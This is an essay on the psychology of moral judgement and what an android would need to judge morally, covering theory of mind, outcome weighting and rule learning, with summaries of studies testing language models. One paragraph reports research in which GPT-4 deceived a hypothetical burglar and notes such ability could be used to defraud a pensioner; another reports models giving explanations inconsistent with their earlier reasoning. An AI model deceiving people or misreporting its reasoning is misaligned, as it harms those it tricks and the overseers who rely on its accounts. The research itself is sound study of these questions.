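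A distracted adult who condemns Grace because her co-worker is dead and she put the powder in the cup has still made a moral judgement, though a poor one. So some moral judgements that assign blame probably don't require theory of mind. Even a stable moral system might not require it. Barrett and Saxe cite evolutionary models in which cooperation survives although everyone rewards and punishes only visible acts and their results. They also discuss a survey of ethnographies in which 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule that imposed the same penalty for a harm, usually a death, whatever the person responsible had intended. English law treats speeding similarly, in that a driver's ignorance of his speed is no defence.

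Even people who usually care a great deal about intention also give it less weight when judging some offences. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* describes experiments in which participants judged unknowing incest with a long-lost sibling to be worse than accidentally poisoning a cousin with peanuts. An android without theory of mind could presumably learn to condemn such incest.

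The android would have more trouble with a failed attempt, because there is no harm to trace back to anyone. A designer might give it the rule that nobody may put the contents of a container marked "toxic" into another person's coffee. The android would then reach the usual verdict on Grace without considering her state of mind. But suppose the label is in Hungarian, which Grace can't read, and a guide has told her the container holds sugar. Following the rule, the android would wrongly condemn her. The designer could add an exception for people who can't read the label, another for people who have been misinformed, and so on. If the exceptions eventually covered every such case, the android would be keeping track of what people believe, and it would be hard to deny that it had some theory of mind.

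Theory of mind does not seem necessary for every single judgement, but it is much more plausibly necessary for the full range of judgements that people make. Moral competence also requires judging for the right reasons. When the usual excuse for an accident is that the person didn't know, an agent can excuse her for the right reason only if it is sensitive to what she knew.

### Testing language models

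False-belief tasks can be written as stories, so psychologists began giving them to language models soon after the models became good at conversation. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) used 40 tasks, each with eight versions. The character had a false belief in some versions and a true one in others, and a model had to get all eight right to pass the task. The oldest models passed none of the tasks, while GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as a six-year-old child.

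But some models showed signs of relying on familiar patterns. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) changed a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. A version of GPT-3.5 still answered that the person looking at the bag would think it was full of chocolate. Kosinski's true-belief versions guard against some of this, since a model that always answers as if the character were mistaken would fail them.

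*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, is closer to the problem of moral judgement because it tests whether a model can use a belief it has correctly attributed to someone. In one story, a woman picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps are mouldy, but she can't see inside the can. Gu and colleagues asked models whether she knew about the mould, whether she would pay or report the problem, and, if she paid, whether this was reasonable. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that she didn't know. It did much worse at predicting what she would do, and worse still at judging whether paying was reasonable. Its performance improved when it was reminded of its answer about what she knew.

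Moran and colleagues similarly found that a correct answer about a belief did not guarantee the usual judgement of the person who held it. The resemblance may be superficial, since the autistic adults were giving considered judgements on which people can reasonably disagree, while GPT-4o was wrong about the crisps. But both results suggest that a false-belief score is a poor substitute for a test of judgement.

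By 2025, some researchers had concluded that the tests needed to change. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2025) distinguishes predicting what another agent will do from adapting one's own behaviour to it. Riemer et al. found that models could be good at predicting and still respond badly to a partner with a very simple strategy. An android among other social creatures would need both abilities. These failures were found in particular models, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they may not make the same mistakes.

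A direct test of moral verdicts would give a model all four versions of Grace's story and check whether its judgement changes with her belief, as people's judgements do. Guilherme Almeida and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning*, repeating eight experiments on human moral and legal judgement with four language models. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's. But even where a model's answers correlated strongly with people's, they tended to show larger effects and to vary less from one answer to the next. A model with these tendencies when judging intentions might excuse every accident and condemn every failed attempt, even though human participants disagree about such cases.

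The original Grace stories are a weak test on their own, because they have been in print since 2007 and a model's training data may include both the stories and the verdicts. Better tests would be the version with the Hungarian label, or one that never says what Grace believes but mentions that she saw someone refill the container from a sugar bag. If a model's verdicts still match Grace's belief across changes like these, and irrelevant changes don't affect them, the model is probably using her belief. The choice of human comparison group also matters, because a model that excused a man for poisoning a well by mistake would agree with most people in Los Angeles and disagree with many elsewhere.

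### What a con artist knows

Theory of mind is also not sufficient for moral competence, and the clearest human evidence comes from the same stories. Young and her colleagues gave them to nine patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. All nine judged failed attempts to harm *less* wrong than accidents, the reverse of the normal pattern. Moran and colleagues say that these patients seemed able to understand what Grace intended but not to respond to it emotionally. That explanation favours the sentimentalist, though others may be possible. On any of them, the patients apparently knew that Grace was trying to kill someone but gave her intention little weight because nobody was hurt.

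Some people use their insight into others to do harm even though they mind doing it, or at least know they should. A con artist who calls a pensioner and claims to be from her bank has to keep track of what she believes, what she suspects and what would reassure her, and he may well be better at this than her own children. People with psychopathy can also be skilled manipulators.

Language models can also use theory of mind to deceive. In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, Thilo Hagendorff (2024) told models about a burglar who wants the most expensive item in a house and asks which room it is in. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer in about 99% of the simple scenarios. To do so, it had to connect what it told the burglar with what he would then believe and where he would go. Most people would think it is all right to lie to a burglar, so the result is not evidence of bad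 character. But a model can use the same ability to trick a pensioner into sending savings to the wrong account.

A con artist and an honest bank clerk might agree about all of a pensioner's beliefs, including her mistaken belief that her money is going somewhere safe. The clerk treats her mistake as a reason to stop the transfer, while the con artist treats it as a reason to hurry. Theory of mind can't explain this difference, because both understand her beliefs correctly. To judge the transfer wrong, an artificial agent would also have to recognise what losing the money would mean for her, or that taking it would be theft.

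## Outcome evaluation and concern for others

A con artist who phones a pensioner can foresee that she will lose her savings, feel frightened and ashamed, and perhaps struggle to heat her flat next winter. He calculates outcomes at least as well as an honest bank clerk. If May means only this by the "calculation of outcomes", the second capacity on his list, an android could have that capacity in full and still see nothing wrong with fraud.

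### Prediction and weight

Evaluating outcomes with concern for others requires predicting what an act will cause, including how good or bad the result will be for each person, and deciding how much each person's gain or loss should count. An agent can fail at one task while succeeding at the other. A child who feeds a dog chocolate as a treat cares about the dog but doesn't know that chocolate is poisonous to it. A con artist may correctly predict how much a pensioner will lose but give that loss too little weight to change his plans.

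Prediction is clearly domain-general, but weighing outcomes is harder to classify. Someone choosing between a cheap flat and a short commute is weighing two benefits to themselves. Giving weight to someone else's loss requires something more. May's list of capacities doesn't include it, though it could be among the goals he thinks the android would need.

### Greene's two processes

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. The psychologist Fiery Cushman describes the two best-known cases in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to throw a person in front of the trolley. A great majority of people would divert the trolley, but only a small minority would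 throw the person.

Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. Slow, controlled reasoning about the number of lives saved inclines people towards the sacrifice in both cases. A fast, emotional response to harming someone at close quarters makes them reluctant to push the person but not to use the switch. Researchers call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that people should maximise overall welfare. They call refusal "deontological", after theories that hold some acts to be wrong even when they lead to better results. These labels describe people's answers, and their reasons may be quite different from those the theories give.

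Several findings fit the theory. Utilitarian answers are associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports controlled thought. Giving people a second mental task slows their utilitarian answers. Raising their serotonin levels with a drug makes them more likely to refuse the sacrifice, and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes them less likely to. Cushman notes that the last three effects appear only in dilemmas like the push.

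Other findings fit less well. May, Workman and colleagues report in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that the original contrast between close-quarters and other dilemmas rested largely on response times and came from a handful of the roughly 60 dilemmas. Researchers have also written dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. Lying to save a life might be an everyday example, since few people need to calculate before approving of it.

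### Values for acts and values for outcomes

Cushman keeps the two processes but rejects the idea that one is cognitive and the other emotional. A person who is indifferent to whether people live won't prefer saving five just because five is more than one. The reluctance to push, meanwhile, depends on quite detailed information. People object more when the agent uses bodily force and when the victim's death is a means to saving the others. The victim's body stops the trolley in the push case, whereas the five in the switch case would survive even if the side track were empty.

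He describes the two processes instead as two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-based* learner uses an internal model of what leads to what to compare possible courses of action, and tends to choose the one with the best expected outcome. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each act, based on the rewards and punishments that followed it in the past, but keeps no record of why the act was rewarding. Burr and Keeling give the example of someone who knows a video game well and is asked to lose it as quickly as possible. They can do this because they know what kills the player. A model-free system that has only been rewarded for winning would have to learn the game again.

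In morality, the model-based system assigns negative value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, while the model-free system assigns it to actions, such as hitting. Alisabeth Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, says that on this view the push dilemma is a conflict between the value of saving five lives and the disvalue of pushing a man off a bridge. Greene and Young (2020) also focus on value, reviewing research, often within a dual-process framework, on how the brain acquires and adjusts different representations of it.

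Some of Cushman's best evidence comes from an experiment in which he and his colleagues had people perform pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. They knew nobody would get hurt, and watching should have brought an injury to mind just as easily, so they seem to have been reacting to performing the act.

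In a related study, people rated how upset they would be by various events and later judged sacrificial dilemmas. Some events involved a violent act without harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and others involved harm without a violent act, such as seeing a football player break his leg. Being upset by the acts strongly predicted refusing the sacrifice, even when the tasks were two years apart. Being upset by the harm predicted refusal weakly or not at all, although it correlated with a standard measure of empathic concern. This suggests that answers to these dilemmas reflect how people feel about violent acts more than how much they care for others.

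An android could learn both by storing values for actions and by predicting their outcomes. If its neighbours scolded it whenever it pushed someone, it would come to avoid pushing, which would usually be right. But if it relied only on the stored value, it would also hesitate to push a child out of the path of a car. It would need a model of what the push would do, and some reason to care whether the child lived.

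### Callousness or the greater good

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approve of pushing more often than others do. They might care more about saving the five, or they might just mind killing the one less. The dilemma can't separate these explanations, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a person gives each stranger's life the weight *w* and has an aversion *a* to the act of pushing. They approve of the push if five lives outweigh one life plus the aversion:

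5*w* > *w* + *a*, or 4*w* > *a*

Doubling *w* has the same effect on the answer as halving *a*. Someone with no aversion would approve of the push even if they barely cared about strangers' lives.

People with psychopathy and people with frontotemporal dementia also give more utilitarian answers, although people with psychopathy typically show little concern for others. May, Workman and colleagues cite research from 2015 that attributes some of these answers to callousness, and a 2018 study that disagrees. May says it is unclear whether the patients' answers come from concern for the greater good or from a willingness to do harm.

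The explanation may differ between groups. May, Workman and colleagues describe adults with ventromedial damage as lacking gut feelings that guide decisions, but not as callous or remorseless. The nine such patients who judged the Grace stories rated accidental harm worse than failed attempts to harm, so the victim's death evidently mattered to their verdicts. This would fit a low *a* and a fairly normal *w*. In psychopathy, both may be low. A better test of *w* would require people to sacrifice something for others, such as their own money for strangers, since approving of a push in a story requires no sacrifice.

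### A formula for concern

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a mathematical account of how a learner could come to give other people weight. They start with an agent that values only its own welfare, R. They then define a less selfish agent *i*, whose utility also includes the welfare of every other person *j*:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

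The number γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent cares about others in general compared with itself. At 0, the agent is entirely selfish. Each α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about one particular person. The agent predicts the possible results of each act, calculates U for each result, and averages these values, weighted by probability. The predictions are separate from γ and α, so the con artist could estimate everybody's R very accurately, but his α for the pensioner would be close to zero.

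Suppose Ben can give up two units of welfare, say by spending his evening carrying a piano, and his neighbour will gain five. If he does nothing, neither gains or loses. Helping is worth it to him if

(1 − γ)(−2) + γα(5) > 0

which means that γα/(1 − γ) must be greater than 2/5, or 0.4. This ratio is the weight of the neighbour's welfare relative to Ben's own. If γ is one half, α itself has to be above 0.4. If α is 1, γ has to be above 2/7, or about 0.29. So Ben can help without being anything like impartial, as long as a unit of his neighbour's welfare counts for more than two fifths of a unit of his own.

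An observer can infer Ben's relative weight from his choices. If he helps at a cost of two but refuses when the cost is four and the gain is still five, his relative weight is probably between 0.4 and 0.8. The observer can't be certain because the model lets people choose inconsistently, so they usually but not always pick the option with the higher utility. With γ at one half and the level of consistency used in the simulations, Ben would help with the piano about 78% of the time if his α were 0.5 and about 22% of the time if it were 0.3. If the observer thought these two values equally likely to begin with, one evening of help would make 0.5 about 3.5 times as likely as 0.3. After three such evenings, it would be more than 40 times as likely.

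### Learning whom to count

Nobody could learn a separate α for every person they might meet. In the model, each α mostly comes from a few general principles about how much weight to give kin, members of one's own group, people with whom one exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody. A learner who sees that Ben puts great weight on kin can guess how he will treat a cousin of his whom she has never met. She also assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights, so she can use what she learns about Ben to make guesses about his neighbours.

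Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, in which the learner mostly saw decisions by its own kin and group. It soon inferred how much weight these agents gave to others' welfare, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain.

The model assumes that people who help others aren't doing it to gain something later. An observer who relied on it would misread a con artist who brings a pensioner flowers for a month before asking for her bank details. To recognize the deception, the observer would need to consider what he was planning, which takes theory of mind.

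Working out other people's weights is only prediction. The con artist may know how much the pensioner's daughter cares about her mother without caring any more about the pensioner himself. The model therefore adds a step in which learners move their own weights towards those of the people they value. Suppose a girl values her mother at 0.8 and a neighbour at 0.2. Her mother gives the kin principle a weight of 0.6, and the neighbour gives it 0.1. The girl adopts the average of their weights, weighted by how much she values each person: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Since she now puts more weight on kin, she values her relatives more. Their views then start to influence her, and the process repeats.

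A second adjustment reconciles principles with attachments to particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave, and finds that his principles give Jim less weight than his feelings do. He can reduce the conflict by changing his principles, which may then give more weight to other black people too. When a quarter of the simulated agents in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles became dominant within three generations. When they formed attachments mainly to people they already dealt with, it took about ten. Without this adjustment, there was little or no change. The adjustment can also narrow people's concern for others, since hatred of one person can lower the weight they give to that person's whole group.

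This learning starts with some concern for others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the inclination to give other people's welfare some weight as part of a universal human core that nobody has to learn, and their learner begins with an attachment to a caregiver. In their model, a learner pays attention to other people's weights only in proportion to how much it values those people. If it values nobody, every term in the sum is zero, and it has no reason to change. An android that made perfect predictions but cared about nobody could therefore live in this society for centuries and remain completely selfish.

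If the model is right about learning, the android must start with some concern for at least one person, in addition to having May's three capacities and good company. That seems a modest requirement, since the attachment in the model is a number that an engineer could set, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that learn values in this way. They list empathy, love, stories and arguments among the sources of people's attachments, but don't model how any of these work. The model therefore can't show whether the initial concern has to be an emotion.

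### Wildfires and wrongness

An agent that can predict outcomes, give weight to other people and store values for kinds of act may seem to have all it needs for moral judgement. The philosopher Julia Haas raises a version of this idea as an objection to May. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) argues that people unconsciously infer how much harm an act did and how involved the agent was in causing it. For example, they judge harm somewhat more harshly when it is a means than when it is a side effect. May cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies with over 24,000 participants, which found this effect to be small but real.

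Haas (2019), in *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition*, accepts that people are sensitive to consequences, personal harm and similar factors, but denies that this shows rule-based inference, because domain-general valuation could also explain it. On May's account, a bystander who refuses to push one man to save five has unconsciously applied a principle about harming people as a means. On a valuation account, she may instead have combined the value of five lives with the disvalue of pushing, much as a shopper combines price and taste when choosing apples.

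The 2023 article contains a reply, though May addresses it to sentimentalists and doesn't mention Haas's objection. He argues that value alone is neither specific to moral judgement nor sufficient for it. People and many other animals give wildfires a negative value, and wildfires are bad, but that doesn't make them morally wrong. A rat may likewise refuse to eat from a trough because it has learned to expect punishment there. May says these cases lack "something like the application of a rule or similar categorization".

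May seems right that a moral judgement needs more than a negative value. A defender of valuation could reply that people assign values to acts, such as starting a wildfire, as well as to events, such as the wildfire itself. This doesn't help much, because many people hate unblocking drains without thinking it immoral. But the extra ingredient may not have to be a rule about kinds of act. Suppose a man won't give up two units of welfare to save his neighbour from losing fifty. An observer could infer how little weight he gives his neighbour, compare it with the weight she thinks he owes, and judge him on the difference. She would need a standard for how much weight he owes, but not a rule such as "do not lie" or "do not push".

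May might well count this as a "similar categorization", in which case he and Haas are closer than they first appear. They co-wrote *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, and both explain moral judgement with general-purpose mechanisms. Their disagreement matters for the android's design, since on Haas's view the android might not need a separate capacity for applying rules. Haas has since proposed modelling artificial moral cognition with simple simulated worlds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an extended version of their formula that allows for rules by reducing an act's value to the extent that it breaks a rule the agent cares about. How the agent could learn such rules is a further problem.

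### The cost of looking ahead

Even an android with generous weights and a good model of the world can't trace every consequence of every act. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues work out what this limit implies. They distinguish the *breadth* of moral thinking, which is the number of people and relationships an agent represents, from its *depth*, which is the number of steps ahead it looks. Their simplified cost formula is

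cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, *p* is at least 1, and α and β are constants (this α has nothing to do with Ben's). With a fixed budget, more breadth means less depth. Breadth also grows faster than the number of people, because it includes the links between them. Five people who all affect one another have ten links, so *b* is 15. Ten such people have 45 links, so *b* is 55. If *p* is 1 and the first term is negligible, an agent that could look 20 steps ahead for the five can look only about five steps ahead for the ten.

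Kanwal and colleagues give the example of a moderator trying to reduce polarisation in a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctioning all three is better over two steps, but sparing the connector is better over ten, because the sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly and the backlash comes later. A well-meaning moderator who looked only two steps ahead would therefore make things worse. So would one who treated all three as a single group of troublemakers, because they could not then choose to spare the connector.

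Rules reduce the computation that such problems require by removing options before the agent evaluates them. An agent that never considers lying needn't predict the effects of thousands of possible lies. Kanwal and colleagues interpret deontological ethics partly in this way, and virtue ethics as a policy the agent learns in advance so that it needn't look ahead at all. They call these interpretations caricatures, and their paper presents a formal framework without an experiment. The framework also takes the value of each outcome as given, so it can explain why an android that already cares about people would use rules, but not how the android would come to care.

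### The reasons language models give

Language models can talk about both outcomes and rules, but their explanations may not show how they reach moral judgements. For the 2025 paper *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Keenan Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave models more than 600 different trolley problems and classified the reasons in their responses as concerning either consequences or duties. The models tended to favour duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but shifted noticeably towards consequences when they explained their answers afterwards.

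At least one of these accounts, and possibly both, must therefore be an incomplete guide to how the models reached their answers. People's explanations can be unreliable in the same way. Cushman notes that people who condemn consensual incest between siblings often cite possible harms, but still condemn it after accepting that there were none.

Changing the outcomes and checking whether the verdict changes would be more informative. If a model's stated reason for diverting the trolley is that more people would survive, its answer should change when the larger group is on the side track. Researchers could also present it with many trades like Ben's, varying the loss, the gain and the person who benefits, to find the point at which it stops recommending help. If that point were the same for a stranger as for an employee of the company that built the model, this would be some evidence that the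 model weighs people's interests impartially, whatever reasons it gave.

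## Rule categorisation and the question of inborn moral concepts

A four-year-old girl pushes over another child's tower of blocks, and the teacher says, "Don't do that!" The girl learns that she mustn't push towers over. She is unlikely to conclude that she must also stop other towers from falling, although nothing the teacher said rules this out. She treats pushing a tower over differently from letting it fall, even though the blocks end up on the floor either way.

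May's third capacity is sorting kinds of act in this way, as keeping or breaking a general rule. How children learn to do this is puzzling. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on family conversations which suggests that young children get little explicit instruction in moral rules, and that most of it consists of words like "no!" and "don't!". If children can use general learning abilities to learn the distinction between causing harm and allowing it from so little instruction, an android could presumably learn it too. If children need inborn moral concepts, engineers would have to build these into the android, and it would no longer be the android May describes.

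### Rules about teacups

People draw such distinctions even when little is at stake. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) wrote versions of the trolley dilemmas with as little emotional force as possible. In one pair of stories, a mother forbids her children to break her teacups. A boy sees a toy train heading for five cups and diverts it, so that it breaks only one. A girl throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from breaking five. More participants said that the girl had broken the rule than said the boy had, which is much the same asymmetry as in the original dilemmas.

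In another experiment, Nichols and Mallon found that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. Someone can think that the girl broke her mother's rule and was right to do so. Rule categorisation therefore seems to be separate from adding up the damage, and it can occur without a gruesome act.

### Mikhail's grammar of acts

Mikhail proposes an inborn moral grammar, modelled on Chomsky's linguistics. His slides for a 2017 talk, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, describe the inborn part as a universal grammar that turns a child's limited experience into the grammar of a particular morality, much as Chomsky's universal grammar does for a particular language.

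On this theory, a person who hears a story first works out unconsciously what causes what, in what order, and for what purpose. When someone pushes a man in front of a trolley, the push is already battery, meaning bodily contact the victim hasn't agreed to. The trolley then hits the man, which is also battery, and the five workers are safe only after that. So the battery is a means of saving them. When a bystander throws the switch, the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. It hits the man on the side track later, so this battery is a side effect. The grammar then applies a principle that treats battery as a means more strictly than battery as a side effect.

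In an early experiment with 40 people, Mikhail and his colleagues got the usual verdicts on the switch and the push, but the participants couldn't explain the difference. One wrote, "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

The "poverty of the stimulus" argument starts from judgements like these. They depend on abstract properties, such as being a means or a side effect, that hardly anyone teaches children. Children's experience also fits many simpler rules, such as "keep the number of injuries down" or "never touch anyone", yet children arrive at the subtle ones. Mikhail's examples also include the duty to rescue and the prohibition on taking unreasonable risks.

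The participants' puzzlement gives this argument only limited support, because people can learn a rule without being able to state it. Most English speakers can't say why they live *in* a town but *on* an island, even though they learned this usage. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the evidence is too poor for any general learning procedure to learn the rules from, and Nichols disputes this.

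Prinz suspects that the idea of an inborn moral faculty appeals to people partly because it makes human beings look nobler. The idea also offers an explanation of why people everywhere seem to have moral rules. Prinz's suspicion may be right, but that wouldn't show that the idea is false.

### The size principle

Nichols doesn't think that children learn rules the way a rat learns to avoid a shock. May quotes him as saying that only "a sadistic parent" would choose this method over telling the child the rule. May thinks that both kinds of learning probably play a part. Parents who forbid lying seldom list the exceptions, and children find out over the years that nobody punishes them for white lies.

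A child who is told a rule still has to work out how broadly it applies. Nichols and colleagues propose that children do this using the *size principle*, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. If a child hears the word "dog" three times, each time for a Dalmatian, she has some reason to think it means Dalmatian, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a coincidence if the word meant any dog.

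The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose that a rule *h* forbids |*h*| kinds of incident, all equally likely to come up as examples. The probability of a particular series of *n* examples, all of which the rule forbids, is

P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

In the nursery, the narrow rule might be "don't knock towers over", which covers four kinds of incident: pushing a tower, kicking it, throwing something at it, and pulling out a block. The wide rule, "don't let towers fall", covers these and four more: ignoring a wobble, leaving a ball to roll into the tower, not warning a classmate who is backing towards it, and leaving the door open on a windy day. At first, the girl thinks the two rules are equally likely.

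The teacher then objects to a push. This example has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one, so the probability of the narrow rule rises to

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3

If the teacher objects to three incidents, all of them of the first four kinds, the probability becomes

(1/4)³ / [(1/4)³ + (1/8)³] = (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/512) = 8/9

Each further example doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. But if the teacher tells off a child even once for ignoring a wobble, the narrow rule must be wrong, because it doesn't forbid that.

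The girl has learned the distinction between doing and allowing without using anything specific to morality, and without anyone telling her that letting a tower fall is all right. May explains that Nichols accounts for the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm in a similar way. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. The outcomes people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so a child who has only seen adults object to intended harm should favour the narrower rule, which forbids only intended harm.

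The calculation assumes that the teacher's examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids, but teachers notice a kick more easily than a failure to close the door. If the teacher only catches the four active kinds of incident, each has a probability of 1/4 under both rules, and the probability of the narrow rule stays at 1/2 however many examples the girl sees. A good statistician would therefore ask how the teacher came by the examples before drawing conclusions from them.

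May adds that many moral rules are wide. People wrong one another when they leave debts unpaid, emails unanswered or dishes unwashed, or when they forget birthdays. Nichols can account for these rules if children hear complaints about omissions, and they do, for example when they forget to feed a pet. A full theory would have to show that the complaints children hear match both the narrow and the wide rules they end up with.

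### Why one example was enough

In the nursery example, one violation raised the probability of the narrow rule only to 2/3, but people in experiments are more decisive. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that in the 2016 experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants who saw just one person break an unfamiliar rule by intentionally causing an outcome inferred that the rule was *act-based*, meaning that it forbade producing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone gives fairly weak grounds for this inference after a single example, so the participants probably expected act-based rules from the start.

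A nativist can say that this expectation is inborn, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it as an *overhypothesis*, an expectation about a whole class of hypotheses. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea, and the usual illustration is bags of marbles. Someone who opens ten bags and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour learns to expect this of bags, so after drawing one blue marble from an eleventh bag, she will guess that the rest are blue too. In the same way, a child who has found that nine rules out of ten are act-based can give the next rule a 90% chance of being act-based before seeing any examples of it. With the nursery's numbers, a single push would then raise this to about 95%.

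Ayars and Nichols tested the idea in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three "consequence-based" rules, which prohibited allowing an outcome. Those who learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants read examples either of laws that applied to acts or of laws that applied even to accidents. Those who read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

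The expectation responds to evidence, as a learned expectation would, but inborn tendencies also respond to experience. Babies dislike bitter tastes, for example, and many grow up to drink black coffee. The participants had also spent their whole lives among rules, so the studies show how people revise an expectation they already have, but not where it came from.

If children do learn the expectation, most of the rules around them must be act-based, which raises the question of why. According to May, Nichols answers that such rules serve human aims better because they are easy to follow and enforce. May points out that a nativist would say almost the same about rules in the Pleistocene. The android's designers needn't settle this, because the android can learn the expectation from the rules around it if most of them are act-based.

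### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of a group. They told 480 adults about an island that, in most versions, was home to two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each kind wore ribbons. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all of the same kind, each with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer of the other kind was also breaking the rule.

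If Glerks make up a fifth of the population and all four offenders are Glerks, the rule probably applies only to Glerks. If they make up four fifths, four Glerk offenders would be unsurprising even if the rule applied to everyone. The table compares the adults' answers with those of an ideal learner who uses the size principle and starts with no preference for either rule.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Ideal learner's probability that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
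|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the right direction but much less than the formula requires. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior bias towards rules that apply to everyone. Some such bias is unavoidable, because a learner with no preferences would conclude from the size principle that a rule forbids only the cases it has seen.

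However, no single bias fits these figures. For the formula to give 28% in the first row, a learner would have to start out thinking a universal rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one. For it to give 48% in the last row, the learner would have to think a universal rule only a little over twice as likely. The comparison is rough, since the share of people who give an answer isn't the same as one person's degree of confidence, and some participants may have been guessing. But it suggests that adults notice how surprising a sample is without following the formula.

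Nichols's theory is about children, but the children's results are harder to reconcile with it. When the offenders' group was small, 33% of the seven- and eight-year-olds' usable answers confined the rule to that group, compared with 18% when it was large. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size. When Partington and colleagues asked children to put the rule into their own words, even the younger ones showed some sensitivity to group size. But the argument from scant evidence concerns distinctions that children are supposed to draw at three or four. If they can't reliably use this kind of evidence about rules until they are seven, it is harder to believe that they learned the earlier distinctions from it. In Nichols's favour, children under four make similar statistical inferences about what other people like.

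The experiments count against one inborn bias. Some psychologists think that children automatically treat whatever a group does as a rule for that group alone. On the island, the youngest children erred in the opposite direction. In *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir had already argued that researchers were measuring bias against random guessing, a poor standard because a rational learner wouldn't guess at random either.

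A rational learner can still acquire a tribal morality. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. An android that grew up with them and applied the size principle correctly would reach the same view. Learning the rule accurately would not make it any better able to ask whether villagers deserved the same protection.

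### What nobody has forbidden

No list of rules covers everything. If a child has been told not to play in the living room and nobody has mentioned the attic, she needs a way to decide whether she may play there. She might assume that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty. Or she might assume that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden, the principle of residual prohibition. Mikhail includes such a principle in the moral grammar, while Nichols thinks that people can infer one from how others teach them.

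The inference relies on the teacher being well informed and helpful. Such a teacher will list what is forbidden if nearly everything is allowed, and what is allowed if nearly everything is forbidden, because the shorter list is quicker to give. Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, report that learners taught prohibitions infer that everything else is allowed, while learners taught permissions infer that everything else is forbidden.

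Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated this with rules for mice on a farm with four barns. Nichols was also an author, so the paper brings together a leading nativist, Mikhail, and his leading critic. Some adults read that mice must not visit the red or the yellow barn. They then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6, and their average was 5.7. Others read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and their average was 1.9.

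Children aged four to six answered similarly. Of the 35 who had heard two prohibitions, 25 said that the green barn was okay. Of the 34 who had heard two permissions, 23 said that it wasn't, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Children and adults differed when the rules stated duties. When told that mice *have to* go into the red and yellow barns, adults leaned towards thinking that Marky could also visit the green one, while 23 of 33 children said he couldn't.

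Since the answers change with the type of rule, neither principle seems to be fixed at birth. A nativist could reply that both are inborn and that experience selects between them. Mikhail's comparison with language is compatible with this reply, because Chomsky's followers have long held that children are born with a set of options and learn which ones their language uses.

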